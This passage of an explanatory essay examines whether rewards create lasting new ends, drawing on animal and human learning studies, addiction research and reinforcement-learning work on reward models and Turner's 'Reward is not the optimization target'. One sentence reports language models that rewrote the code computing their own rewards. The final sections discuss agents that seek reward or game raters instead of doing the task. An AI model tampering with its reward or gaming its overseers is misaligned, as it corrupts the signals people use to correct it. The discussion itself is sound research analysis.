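An animal can also want a cue purely as a means to something else. In another experiment, Burke and colleagues taught five rats that one visual cue, A, predicted pellets of one flavour and that another, B, predicted pellets of a different flavour that rats like equally well. They then played a new sound, X, with A and another, Y, with B. Both pairs were followed by the first flavour. Cue A already predicted this food, so it blocked learning about X. Cue B predicted food that was just as good but tasted different, so the rats could learn from Y only which flavour was coming. They worked about as much for Y as for A, and less for X. In related work that the group published in full in 2008, healthy rats stopped working for a cue like Y once its food had lost its value. Damage to the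 orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, also stopped rats from working for such a cue, though they still worked for an ordinary one. An ordinary cue carries information about both the food's flavour and how good it is, so a rat can presumably want the cue as a means and as an end at once.

Learning what a cue predicts isn't enough to make an animal work for it. When Burke and colleagues damaged the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe, in rats, the animals still learned to respond normally to a cue that came before food. But they worked no harder for that cue than for a control cue, whether or not the food had kept its value. In some rats the damage spread into a neighbouring part of the amygdala, so the experiment doesn't show exactly which cells matter.

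### One step further from the food

The lamp in the earlier example gained value by preceding a sound that preceded food. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and it lets them test what happens to a value further removed from the original reward. In experiments that Robert Rescorla described in 1980, animals first learned that a light meant food. The experimenters then played a tone before the light, without giving any food, until the animals responded to the tone too. They then made the food worthless by letting the animals eat their fill or making them sick. The animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

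The tone had gained its value from the light, but the animals had never received food after the tone. Their response to the light apparently depended on expecting food, so it changed when the food did, while their response to the tone depended on something they had already stored. Fear shows a similar pattern. Rats learned that a light meant an electric shock and that a tone meant the light. The experimenters then showed the light without the shock until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the tone.

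Rigoli concludes that the light was valued both as a means and as an end, while the tone was valued only as an end. He thinks the value of something far removed from the innate reward depends little on that reward. If people are similar, someone who learned to value neatness because it led to praise, and praise because it led to treats, might keep valuing neatness after losing all interest in treats.

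The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the light. Rescorla measured whether the animals responded to the tone, not whether they would work to hear it, and Rigoli points out that nobody has yet run that test after making the food worthless. The tone might simply trigger a response, as a doorbell can make someone stand up without their wanting to hear it. The experiment also involved only two steps, far fewer than there are between a baby's innate rewards and an adult's career.

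### From stored value to reward

Rigoli's explanation of how a cue could become an end starts from planning. A planner needs a reward function and beliefs about what each action leads to. In his example, a person in a kitchen believes that opening the fridge leads to chocolate with a probability of 0.9. Her reward function assigns 10 to the chocolate and 0 to the fridge, so opening the fridge is worth 9 to her, but only as a means to the chocolate. If chocolate began to make her sick and its reward fell to 0, opening the fridge would be worth nothing.

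Learning from prediction errors, by contrast, leaves a single number for each cue, called a cached value, with no record of which reward it came from. In Rigoli's account, the brain first learns a cached value for the cue and later enters it in its reward function when planning. If the fridge has a cached value of 3, opening it would still be worth 3 after the chocolate had become worthless. The same process would explain why the rats pressed a lever for a cue whose food made them sick.

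Rigoli argues that a cached value can count as a reward. One could object that a cached value is by definition an estimate of future rewards, while the reward function contains only the rewards themselves. Rigoli considers this too strict, because anyone who accepts that a reward function can be learned must also accept that a thing can acquire value in its own right, which is what a cached value expresses. He takes the rat experiments as evidence that this happens.

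The reply removes the objection from definition, but the temporal-difference rule could also explain the same experiments. Suppose the cue has a stored value of 0.8, pressing the lever starts at 0, and γ is 1. A press turns on the cue without any food, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. This positive error makes the rat press more, even though the reward r was 0 and the reward function contains only food. The sickness came with the food and not with the cue, so the cue would have kept its stored value of 0.8. On this explanation, the rat presses because pressing has turned out better than expected, whereas on Rigoli's account it presses because it foresees the cue and wants it. The experiments show that the cue's effect on pressing doesn't depend on the current value of the food, but they don't show which mechanism produces it. The difference matters for how long the effect should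 last, because an estimate should fade as the cue keeps appearing without food, as conditioned reinforcement does.

Evolution could have favoured treating some means as ends, even though only the innate rewards contribute to survival. Rigoli suggests that this makes planning manageable. A chess player can't work through every sequence of moves to the end of the game, and a hunter's problem was probably no simpler. If something nearly always leads to innate rewards, an animal can avoid most of the calculation by pursuing it without considering what comes afterwards. Programs that break a task into subgoals save effort in the same way, but they drop a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose, while an animal may keep pursuing a means it has turned into an end. Marklund and colleagues described the same confusion of means with ends as a flaw in a machine's reward function, where it can leave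 an agent stuck at the means forever.

### Four kinds of acquired incentive

Rigoli calls both rewards and punishments "incentives." A neutral cue might acquire value in four ways: it can signal that a reward or a punishment is coming, or that an expected reward or punishment is not.

| What the cue signalled | What it became | Evidence | Did experimenters test whether it was an end? |
|---|---|---|---|
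| Food | Acquired reward | Rats work to produce the cue | Yes, in rats |
| Electric shock or another punishment | Acquired punishment | Rats avoid a lever that produces the cue, and people avoid gambles that come with one | Only indirectly, through the rats' lasting fear of the tone |
| No shock, when one was likely | Acquired reward | Animals prefer options that produce the cue | No |
| No food, when some was likely | Acquired punishment | Pigeons prefer a food cue alone to the same cue together with this one | No |

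Rigoli mentions a simpler way to describe all four, in which a cue takes on the sign of the prediction error that came with it. If an animal expects a shock worth −1 and gets nothing, the error is 0 − (−1) = 1, and the cue for safety becomes attractive. If expected food doesn't come, the error is negative, and the cue that accompanied its absence becomes unpleasant. Relief and disappointment can therefore give value to things that never accompanied a reward or a punishment.

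Evidence of this kind of learning in people is less decisive. In *Neural Coding of Reward-Prediction Error Signals During Classical Conditioning With Attractive Faces* (Bray and O'Doherty, 2007), 28 people saw abstract patterns, some of which regularly came before photographs of attractive or unattractive faces. Afterwards, they rated the patterns that had preceded attractive women as more pleasant than before. Men accounted for most of the change, and attractive male faces had no such effect on either sex. Brain scans showed activity in the lower part of the striatum that tracked the prediction errors. The study measured how pleasant people found the patterns and which ones they preferred, but it did not test whether anyone would work to see them, and it had no equivalent of the sickness test.

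Money is the most common example of an acquired reward. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that money, praise and high marks become especially attractive because they accompany many different innate rewards, but later experiments have given this idea only modest support. Rigoli has proposed instead that a thing's value depends on the number of different situations in which it leads to reward. On this account, which no one has tested systematically, someone who spends money in many markets would come to value it more than someone who spends it in one.

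### Wanting what other people want

People could also acquire new ends by watching others and working out what they want, even if those ends were never paired with innate rewards. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning. He speculates that it helped our ancestors cooperate, because people who want the same things have a reason to coordinate.

In a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura and his colleagues, children who watched an adult attack a doll later attacked the doll more often than children who had not. Rigoli suggests that the children may have concluded that the adult wanted to damage the doll and adopted that aim. Much imitation has other explanations, and the children might instead have copied the movements automatically or hoped to bond with the adult. Rigoli thinks neither explanation covers every case, since people often reproduce the aim of an action with different movements,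 and sometimes do so when nobody is there to bond with.

Several experiments on adults come close to showing such learning, but their results can be explained in another way. In a 2004 study by Henk Aarts and colleagues, reading about a person who was trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about money. The reading seems to have reminded them of a goal they already had rather than given them a new one. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, Najar and colleagues (2020) had people choose between two symbols that paid out money with different probabilities, and sometimes let them watch someone else choose. Their model fitted the results best if seeing another person pick a symbol acted as a small reward for picking it. But the participants knew that the symbols paid money, so, as Rigoli objects, they may have taken the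 other person's choice as a hint about which symbol was more likely to pay.

The best evidence comes from a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek of children aged three to five. Giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance, so the disc seems to have been neutral at first. The children then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what they did to get them. When the experimenters again gave discs for correct answers, this time in a new task, the children's performance improved. Rigoli infers that the children had come to want the disc for its own sake, because they had never seen it lead to anything else of value.

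That inference is a little too strong. A child might want a disc to have what the others have, or because the adults seemed to think discs were worth handing out. The disc would then still be a means to belonging or approval. To rule this out, experimenters would need to remove the social benefit and see whether the children still worked for discs, as Parkinson and colleagues did with the sugar water.

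### Goals that stand in for rewards

Adults will try to obtain a picture if an experimenter tells them it counts as success, even if they haven't watched anyone else do so. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) tested whether the brain then treats the picture as a reward. Participants learned by trial and error which responses were correct. In one condition, they earned points. In the other, they saw two unfamiliar abstract images before each trial and learned which was the goal, and the goal image then signaled success. The images changed from trial to trial, so none could gain value by repeatedly preceding a reward.

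People learned from the goal images, though less well than from points. Brain scans showed similar reward-like signals for both in regions that receive input from dopamine cells. These signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep instructions in mind, had been more active while they took in the goal. However, the prediction-error signal for goal images was not statistically significant in one part of the striatum. The scans also measured blood oxygen rather than dopamine, and the link with prefrontal activity is a correlation. Even so, the results fit Juechems and Summerfield's goal-based view better than a theory in which every learning signal must come from a stored link to food or money.

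Anne Collins, one of McDougle's co-authors, and Gaia Molinaro then investigated why goal images work less well. In their paper *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. Pressing the correct key showed them either "+1" or the goal image. When the goal image changed on every trial, they chose correctly 65% of the time with goal images and 79% with points. When it stayed the same throughout, they chose correctly 76% of the time with goal images and 79% with points. Guessing would have been correct about 33% of the time.

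Molinaro and Collins considered three explanations:

- People might forget which image was the goal. The participants had to press an extra key whenever they got a point or a goal image, and they rarely made mistakes, so forgetting can explain little of the difference.
- Remembering new goals might use up working memory, the small store in which people hold information for immediate use. The gap shrank from 14 percentage points to 3 when the goal stayed the same, which supports this explanation, although repetition could also have made the image more rewarding.
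- A goal image might simply be less rewarding than a point. Participants gave the feeling of getting one 3.41 out of 5 when the goal stayed the same, compared with 3.60 for a point. In the model that best fitted their choices, a goal image counted for 0.94 of a point on average, but the range of uncertainty, from 0.69 to 1.21, included full equality.

The experiment with a constant goal also gives a hint of how people might come to like an assigned goal. Before the instructions, participants liked the image that would later represent the goal no better than the one that would represent failure. By the end, they rated the goal image 0.65 points higher on the five-point scale.

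This doesn't show that the students had come to want the goal image for its own sake. Rigoli notes that someone may follow an experimenter's instructions to feel capable, avoid boredom or win the experimenter's approval. A current task can also override reward without changing what anyone wants. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) sometimes asked people to pick the best option and sometimes the worst. Both their choices and their brain activity depended more on how well an option fitted the task than on how rewarding it was. A person who points out the worst dish on a menu because a friend asks hasn't started to want it. To find out whether the students wanted the image for its own sake, researchers would have to see whether they still sought it after the task was over and nobody cared.

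### From particular things to abstract ends

Many human ends, such as generosity or humility, are more general than visible things like a light, a disc or an abstract image. Rigoli offers a speculative account of how these ends might arise. Suppose that social approval has taught someone to value going to religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to his parents. His brain might abstract "respecting tradition" from what these have in common. He would then pursue this end in new situations, such as planning a funeral, for which nobody has ever rewarded him. No experiment has tested this account, and Rigoli says it isn't clear how the abstraction would work.

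An experiment on a much smaller scale shows that people look for a common rule among their goals, even when nobody tells them to. In Molinaro and Collins (2026), *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, the goal images were simple figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks of trials, a single feature marked every goal, such as being filled in. In others, people had to consider all three features together to recognize a goal. They saw each goal equally often in both cases, but they learned the task better when a single feature was enough, with a confidence interval of 3 to 13 percentage points for the difference. Molinaro and Collins propose that people replace a list of separate goals with a short rule, which they can move into long-term memory, leaving more working memory for learning the task. They leave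 open how the brain does this, and a rule about simple figures is very different from a tradition.

Unlike people in ordinary life, the participants in the experiment also learned whether each figure was a goal and could check a rule against the full set. The man in Rigoli's example has only three habits to generalize from. They fit "respecting tradition", "pleasing my parents" and "belonging to this community" equally well, but these aims would lead him to act in different ways once he moved away from home.

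## Can intense training turn a reward function toward new objects?

When a person comes to care about something she didn't care about before, one could say that her reward function has turned toward a new object. Three different changes fit that description, and a girl who at first finds only her parents' approval rewarding could undergo any of them. She may learn that her parents approve when she tidies her room, so a tidy room gains value for her while approval remains the only reward. She may learn to recognize approval in a form she couldn't read before, such as a mark on an essay, which then triggers the same reward response. Or the tidy room may begin to produce a reward signal of its own, whether or not anybody approves.

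The reward is r = R(φ(o)), where o is an outcome, φ (phi) is the way the learner recognizes it, and R is the rule that turns what she recognizes into a reward. Learning that tidiness leads to approval changes only her value function, while learning to read marks changes φ. R changes only if tidiness becomes rewarding in itself.

These changes would also be reversed in different ways. If her parents stop noticing tidy rooms, a value that depends on their approval should fade as she repeatedly fails to get the approval she expects. If she finds out that the teacher wrote the mark on the wrong essay, the reward should vanish at once, because she no longer takes the mark as approval. Neither event should matter to a girl who finds tidiness itself rewarding. Intense training can mean many repetitions or a strong direct effect on the brain, such as a drug has, and the two have different results.

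### Values that fade and come back

Learned value can certainly attach to new things while the reward function stays fixed. The temporal-difference rule produces this result, and rats that work for a food cue behave as it predicts. It is less clear how long such a value lasts.

Rigoli reports that when a cue repeatedly appears without the innate reward, it gradually stops motivating an animal's choices, which psychologists call extinction. The temporal-difference rule also predicts this. With a learning rate of 0.1, a cue loses a tenth of its remaining value each time nothing follows it, so a cue worth 0.8 falls to about 0.28 after ten unrewarded trials and 0.10 after twenty.

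The old value is not then gone for good, as the same rule would imply. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one chamber often responds again when it meets the cue in a different one, an effect called renewal. The response can also return after a rest, even in the same chamber. Extinction apparently teaches the animal that the cue means nothing here and now, but leaves much of the earlier learning intact, which may be why some fears are so hard to lose long after the danger has passed. In these experiments, the animal only reacts to a cue. Rigoli points out that nobody has established whether a cue that an animal works to obtain would regain its attraction in the same way.

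### Does longer training make a value stick?

Most of what psychologists know about the length of training concerns actions rather than cues. In the early 1980s, Adams trained rats to press a lever for food and then made the food worthless to them. As *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) summarizes, moderately trained rats pressed less, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. Many later studies repeated this result. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit. On the usual account, a habit links a situation directly to a response, so the animal responds without considering the outcome.

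A habit of this kind is not a new goal. The overtrained rat doesn't want the food more than before, since the food's value no longer affects what it does. Long training would then show that behaviour can outlast a desire, not that a desire can shift to a new object. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that the effect isn't completely reliable in animals either.

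This effect has been much harder to find in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009. Their participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of food, for one day or for three, and then ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that food, while those trained for three days kept pressing. Three later studies with the same task or a very similar one found no such difference. One of them, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), reports five failures to induce habits.

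The other two teams found that most of their participants, whatever their training, kept pressing for the food they had just eaten. They concluded that a single day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. The researchers therefore used money instead of food and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. They trained 107 students for one day or three. The length of training made no difference, and most students stopped working for the outcome that now cost them money. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed the two earlier teams' data and found more apparent habits among people for whom the food had lost less of its appeal.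 Balleine's full rats had posed the same problem, because they kept pressing until they learned that the food was no longer worth having.

A different test gave the same result. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. In three experiments, people with three days of extra practice cut back on pressing as much as people with less practice.

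Three days in a laboratory may be too few. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) put a game on people's own phones, which they could open at any hour to dig for gold worth real money. Each visit cost one unit of gold, and about one in three yielded 15. After three or ten days, players got a message that their warehouse was full, so they could gain nothing more that day. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that visits then fell by about 88% in the group with three days of training, and by 77% and 72% in two groups with ten days. Longer training seemed to make people less responsive to the change. But the researchers' score for individual habit was similar after short training (0.47) and long training (0.45), and the proportion of people who stopped completely didn't differ reliably either.

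Another experiment suggests why the effect is hard to detect. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those who had practised one set for longer were more biased towards it when they answered in about half a second to a second. When they had 2.5 to 3 seconds to respond, the bias largely disappeared. Long practice seems to make an action ready sooner, but people can override it if they have a moment to think.

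No one has tested whether longer training makes a cue more of an end in itself. Rigoli suggests that acquired rewards might follow the pattern of Adams's rats and become independent of the original reward only after long training. The obvious experiment would repeat Parkinson's sickness test with rats that had seen the cue followed by sugar water 20, 200 or 2,000 times.

### Old rewards with new inputs

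A fixed reward can respond to new things if its inputs come from parts of the brain that learn. For example, Rigoli describes a child who is eager to play with a new toy and loses interest as she gets to know it. He suggests that one might count the toy as an acquired reward, because biology didn't fix its value, but the rule that new things are rewarding needn't have changed. The child's memory determines what is new to her, so next week the same rule will make a different toy attractive.

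The brain's reward-like responses to McDougle's constantly changing goal images also fit this description. A fixed rule that rewards reaching a goal would produce these responses if memory supplied the goal.

So a reward function can respond to new objects without changing, at least when the objects are novel things or goals that someone keeps in mind for a few seconds. If Byrnes's conjecture about Thought Assessors is right, the same is true of shame, admiration and a sense of justice, and intense training may not be necessary. For example, a man who learns that a remark he took for praise was sarcastic can go from pride to shame in a second because he now understands the remark differently, even though his innate response to contempt has not changed.

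### Addiction

Drugs act directly on the brain's reward system, and repeated use can cause years-long changes in what a person pursues. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, dispute the traditional explanation that people take a drug at first for pleasure and later to avoid withdrawal. They point out that cocaine is addictive although it causes only weak withdrawal, and that people often relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended.

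Their own theory, first published in 1993, combines three findings. Repeated, intermittent use of addictive drugs makes the dopamine system of vulnerable individuals respond more strongly to the drug, a change they call sensitization. This change lasts for months or years after drug use stops. The third finding is that dopamine produces wanting rather than liking. The sight of a syringe or a familiar street corner can therefore attract a user more and more, even if the pleasure from the drug stays the same or declines.

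One way to picture this is as a multiplier on learned value. If a cue is worth 0.5 and the multiplier rises from 1 to 3, the cue's pull rises from 0.5 to 1.5, even though the user has learned nothing new about what the drug does. The multiplier varies with the setting and with states such as stress. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight until it is nearly over and they can soon smoke.

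People can be drawn to a drug without being aware of it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose produced no pleasure and no detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

Some researchers dispute the theory and think addiction comes from too little dopamine activity. They cite brain scans that show fewer dopamine receptors of one type in people with addictions. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could cause this loss, that some studies don't find it, and that the same people often respond unusually strongly to drug cues. Other researchers explain addiction as a habit, but habits can't account for the ingenuity that many users need to raise money and find a seller in new circumstances every day. Robinson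 and Berridge also argue that psychologists are too quick to call any behaviour a habit when it persists after its outcome has lost value, since a very strong want could have the same effect. Researchers also disagree about whether the theory applies to opioids as well as stimulants. Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it does in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*

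Exposure to opioids is not enough on its own to cause addiction. Only 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4% of those who receive opioids from a doctor for pain go on to use them problematically.

Sensitization alters the reward system, since the same drug comes to release more dopamine. But the drug affected that system from the first dose, and its cues become attractive through ordinary learning. The reward function is therefore better described as giving much more weight to something it already rewarded than as turning toward a new object. As a result, the person pursues other goals less. Rigoli similarly argues that experience can change the value of innate rewards, sometimes dramatically, but is unlikely to erase it.

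### Rats that pursued a shock

An animal that pursued something it had always avoided would be stronger evidence that a reward function can turn toward a new object. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) produced such animals by using laser light to stimulate the central amygdala, a small brain region that helps give both rewards and threats their importance.

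In the first experiment, rats could poke their noses into one hole for sugar or another for cocaine, both of which they like. The laser came on only with the sugar for one group and only with the cocaine for another. Both groups chose the reward that came with the laser about 87% of the time and almost ignored the other, while comparison rats chose the two equally often.

Other rats encountered a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire, and the laser came on whenever they were within two centimetres of it. Comparison rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away, and many of them kicked bedding over it. The stimulated rats kept returning to sniff and even chew the rod. They received about five shocks on the first day and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock as the comparison rats did, so the shocks presumably still hurt. When the experimenters put a barrier in front of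 the rod, the stimulated rats climbed over it. They also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod.

The attraction largely depended on the laser. When the experimenters left it off, the rats almost stopped chewing the rod after the first shock, and seven out of eight touched it less than half as often. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and then turned the laser back on.

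| Rats | Average shocks per session, laser on (days 1–3) | Laser off (day 4) | Laser on again (day 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation of amygdala cells in general | 13.9 | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| Stimulation only of cells with the D1 type of dopamine receptor | 14.5 | 2.1 | 11.5 |

Comparison rats averaged 1.75 shocks over the first three days. On the fourth day, without the laser, rats with general stimulation still took slightly more shocks than the comparison rats, which may reflect some learning. But if the training had permanently changed the reward function, the rod should have remained attractive that day. The rats seem to have wanted it mainly while their brains were in an unusual state.

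A simpler explanation is that the laser was itself a reward and the rats touched the rod only to get it. The evidence for this is mixed. In the first study, only 7 of 29 rats worked for the laser alone, and those 7 touched the shock rod no more than the others did. In the second study, about 60% worked for the laser alone, and *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* (2024) reports that rats would lick an empty bottle to receive such stimulation. But the laser did not make rats approach a nearly identical rod that gave no shocks, which is hard to explain if they only wanted the laser. Warlow and colleagues propose that the stimulation amplifies the significance of things that already matter to the animal, whether good or bad. When a tone announced a shock that the rats couldn't avoid, the same stimulation made them more afraid of the tone.

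### How far do adults change?

People's values mostly change under less drastic influences. According to Rigoli, a large body of research suggests that people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults. He infers that people may gain new ends and lose old ones less often as they age, although a radical change in a person's life might still have an effect.

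Migration is one such change. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues asked Ingrian Finns about their values before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. Some of their values had shifted after the move, but a later follow-up found that these shifts had partly reversed. Military service is another. Joshua Jackson and colleagues reported in 2012 that young German men who had done military service were less agreeable afterwards than men who had done civilian service, and that the difference was still there five years later. The researchers had to allow for the fact that less agreeable men were also more likely to choose the army. But agreeableness is a personality trait rather than an end, and it is hard to tell from a questionnaire about values whether someone has a new end or a new belief about means. An immigrant may rate security more highly because she has less of it, not because she has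 begun to want it for its own sake.

Rewarding an activity might even make people want it less. In the usual experiment, researchers pay some people to do an interesting puzzle and ask others to do it for nothing, then leave each person alone with the puzzle and measure how long they continue. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 such experiments in 1999 and found that expected payments and prizes reduced the time people later chose to spend on the activity, while praise increased it. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had analysed 96 experiments in 1994 and found no general harm from rewards, only a small negative effect when people expected a reward for doing the task regardless of how well they did it. Deci and his colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had no interest to lose. Both sides agree that some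 payments reduce interest and that praise doesn't.

The temporal-difference rule alone doesn't explain the damage. Suppose the puzzle is worth 0.3 for its own sake and the payment adds 1. When payment stops, the prediction errors are negative and the value falls from 1.3, but it should settle at 0.3. If it falls further, something else must have changed, perhaps the person's view of why she was doing the puzzle. A reward's effect on a person's ends may therefore depend on how she interprets the reward.

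It remains uncertain whether training can add a lasting new object to the reward function of an animal or a person. Rigoli interprets the cue experiments as showing that it can, but a stored value would explain the same results. The drug and laser studies show that what an animal wants can change enormously, but in neither case did the animal gain a lasting new end.

### When the reward function is a program

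In a machine, researchers can check directly whether the reward function has changed. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the policy but not the code that computes the reward. A program that checks answers to math problems works the same way after a million training steps as before the first. If longer training makes a model attend more to its grader, that is a change in the policy.

Developers commonly hold a learned reward model fixed while they train a language model against it. As the language model changes, it begins to produce responses unlike any that the human judges compared, and the reward model scores these too, sometimes far too generously. The reward function hasn't changed, but it now rewards new things. It does change if developers decide to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. A language model with access to the right files could also change it. In 2024,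 Carson Denison and colleagues reported that language models trained on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards occasionally went on to rewrite the code that computed their own rewards.

A designer can also build a learner that acquires its own reward function. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built one in *Value Internalization* to explain how children keep the values their parents taught them once the parents are no longer there to reward them. They point out that what people find rewarding varies greatly between cultures. For example, people in some cultures find spicy food painful to eat, while people in others find food tasteless without spice.

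Their learner moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square. Each step forward lost the learner 0.045 points, turning on the spot lost it nothing, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points when it reached the green square. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square, which was rational given its rewards. Without discounting, a route with four steps forward had been worth 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 points and was now worth −0.18, so it was better to stay put.

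Another version of the learner also had a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. Its total reward was

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the second network's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. When the caregiver left, this learner began to reward itself, and it went on reaching the green square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

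The internal rewards also helped the learner to learn new tasks. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners on grids with one obstacle and then gave them grids with five. A learner that kept training on its internal rewards did better than one whose policy stayed fixed, and did not differ significantly from one that still received the caregiver's rewards. In another version, a boulder blocked a second player's way, and the caregiver rewarded the learner only when that player reached its goal. The learner kept moving the boulder out of the way after the caregiver had gone.

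In these simulations, the reward function itself comes to cover new objects, and the new rewards don't fade, partly because of the design. The second network learned only from rewards the caregiver had given, so it never treated the caregiver's absence as a reward of 0. If it had, it would have unlearned the value of the green square, as the ordinary learner did. The simulations include no human data, so they show how a child could keep a parent's values but not whether children do it this way.

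The amount of training mattered, but mainly for accuracy. Each time the number of rewards the second network learned from doubled, its error fell about tenfold. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave it only a twelfth of the usual data, the learner collected more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the green square less often, because it had found loops that its faulty internal model scored highly. Better data wouldn't prevent every such mistake. A real caregiver would probably praise the learner for moving the boulder, since its part in helping ends there, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner expect that the learner would then come to value moving boulders for its own sake.

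## Does a machine trained on reward come to want reward?

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. After enough training the robot bins trash reliably, but its goal might be a clean floor or presses of the button, and so far both goals would make it do the same thing. Turner distinguishes them in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) by defining a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. A reward optimizer would press the button itself and leave the trash on the floor. The definition depends only on an agent's choices, so an agent can meet it even if nothing inside it represents reward.

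Many researchers assumed that a sufficiently intelligent agent trained on reward would try to maximize reward. Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, had believed this too.

### Turner's argument

A policy-gradient update uses the reward only to scale a change to the policy, and what that change strengthens depends on what the network was doing when it acted. While the robot puts trash in the bin, its network is presumably processing images of trash and controlling an arm, so the reward strengthens ways of recognizing trash and picking it up. Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends, where the pleasure strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Receiving a reward doesn't by itself produce thoughts about reward, but if the eater had already been thinking about how the pizza would activate her reward circuitry, the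 pleasure would have strengthened that thought too, and she might gradually have come to care about reward itself.

Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. It can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often in future, but nothing in its training has made it want that. If it cares about clean floors, it has a reason not to press, because it would end up pressing the button instead of picking up trash. Turner thinks most people refuse to wirehead for the same reason. He and Quintin Pope later developed this account of learned desires into shard theory.

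Turner argues that selecting for reward need not produce agents that seek it, since evolution selected for descendants, yet people mostly aim at other things. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for agents that seek reward and agents that seek red objects. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares reinforcement learning to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. This produces dogs that sit on command, although no dog has ever had a biscuit. The comparison is loose, since a policy-gradient method adjusts one network gradually, and designers can let that network see its reward.

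The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy also typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would eventually cross the world to take a drug she had never tried, if the drug were rewarding enough. Real agents can't try everything, and some actions would destroy them.

Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its own button each time it acts, and training lasts for 100,000 actions. The chance that it never presses the button is about 90%. If it never does, the reward for pressing never enters an update, so the robot turns out the same whether that reward is 10 or 10 million.

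Turner also concludes that designers should ask what each reward will strengthen in the agent, instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize. Ng's result on rewards for progress gives this some support, since it means a reward's size needn't match how good the designer thinks an outcome is.

Turner stated some of the argument's limits himself. He expected agents to acquire some weaker desire for reward, as people do. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. He also accepted that AIXI, an idealized agent that by definition chooses whatever will bring it the most reward, would wirehead. In September 2023 he added that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a model of the world to plan.

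### When reward and the task nearly coincide

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, objected in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that training should favour reward-seeking over time. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. Turner's example of the red object answers this objection only if the reward matches the task perfectly. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that human ratings never match the task perfectly. An agent can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like.

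The policy with two adjustable scores from the first section gives an idea of how strong this pressure is. Suppose one option, "do the task", earns 0.98 on average and the other, "seek reward", earns 1. The learning rate is again 0.1. If the policy starts by seeking reward 1% of the time, the average update will bring it to 50% after about 27,000 tries. If it starts at 0.01%, it will need about 2.5 million. A small difference in reward can therefore eventually lead the policy to mostly seek reward, but how long that takes depends heavily on how often it does so at the start. These numbers only illustrate the pattern, because a real network isn't a choice between two fixed options.

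Byrnes replied to Christiano and Finnveden that other pressures in training might outweigh a small advantage in reward. For instance, developers often penalize certain changes to a network, which could favour a policy that scores slightly lower. He also thought that an agent that already wanted to complete the task and understood its own situation might avoid experiences that would change what it wanted.

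### The two-armed machine

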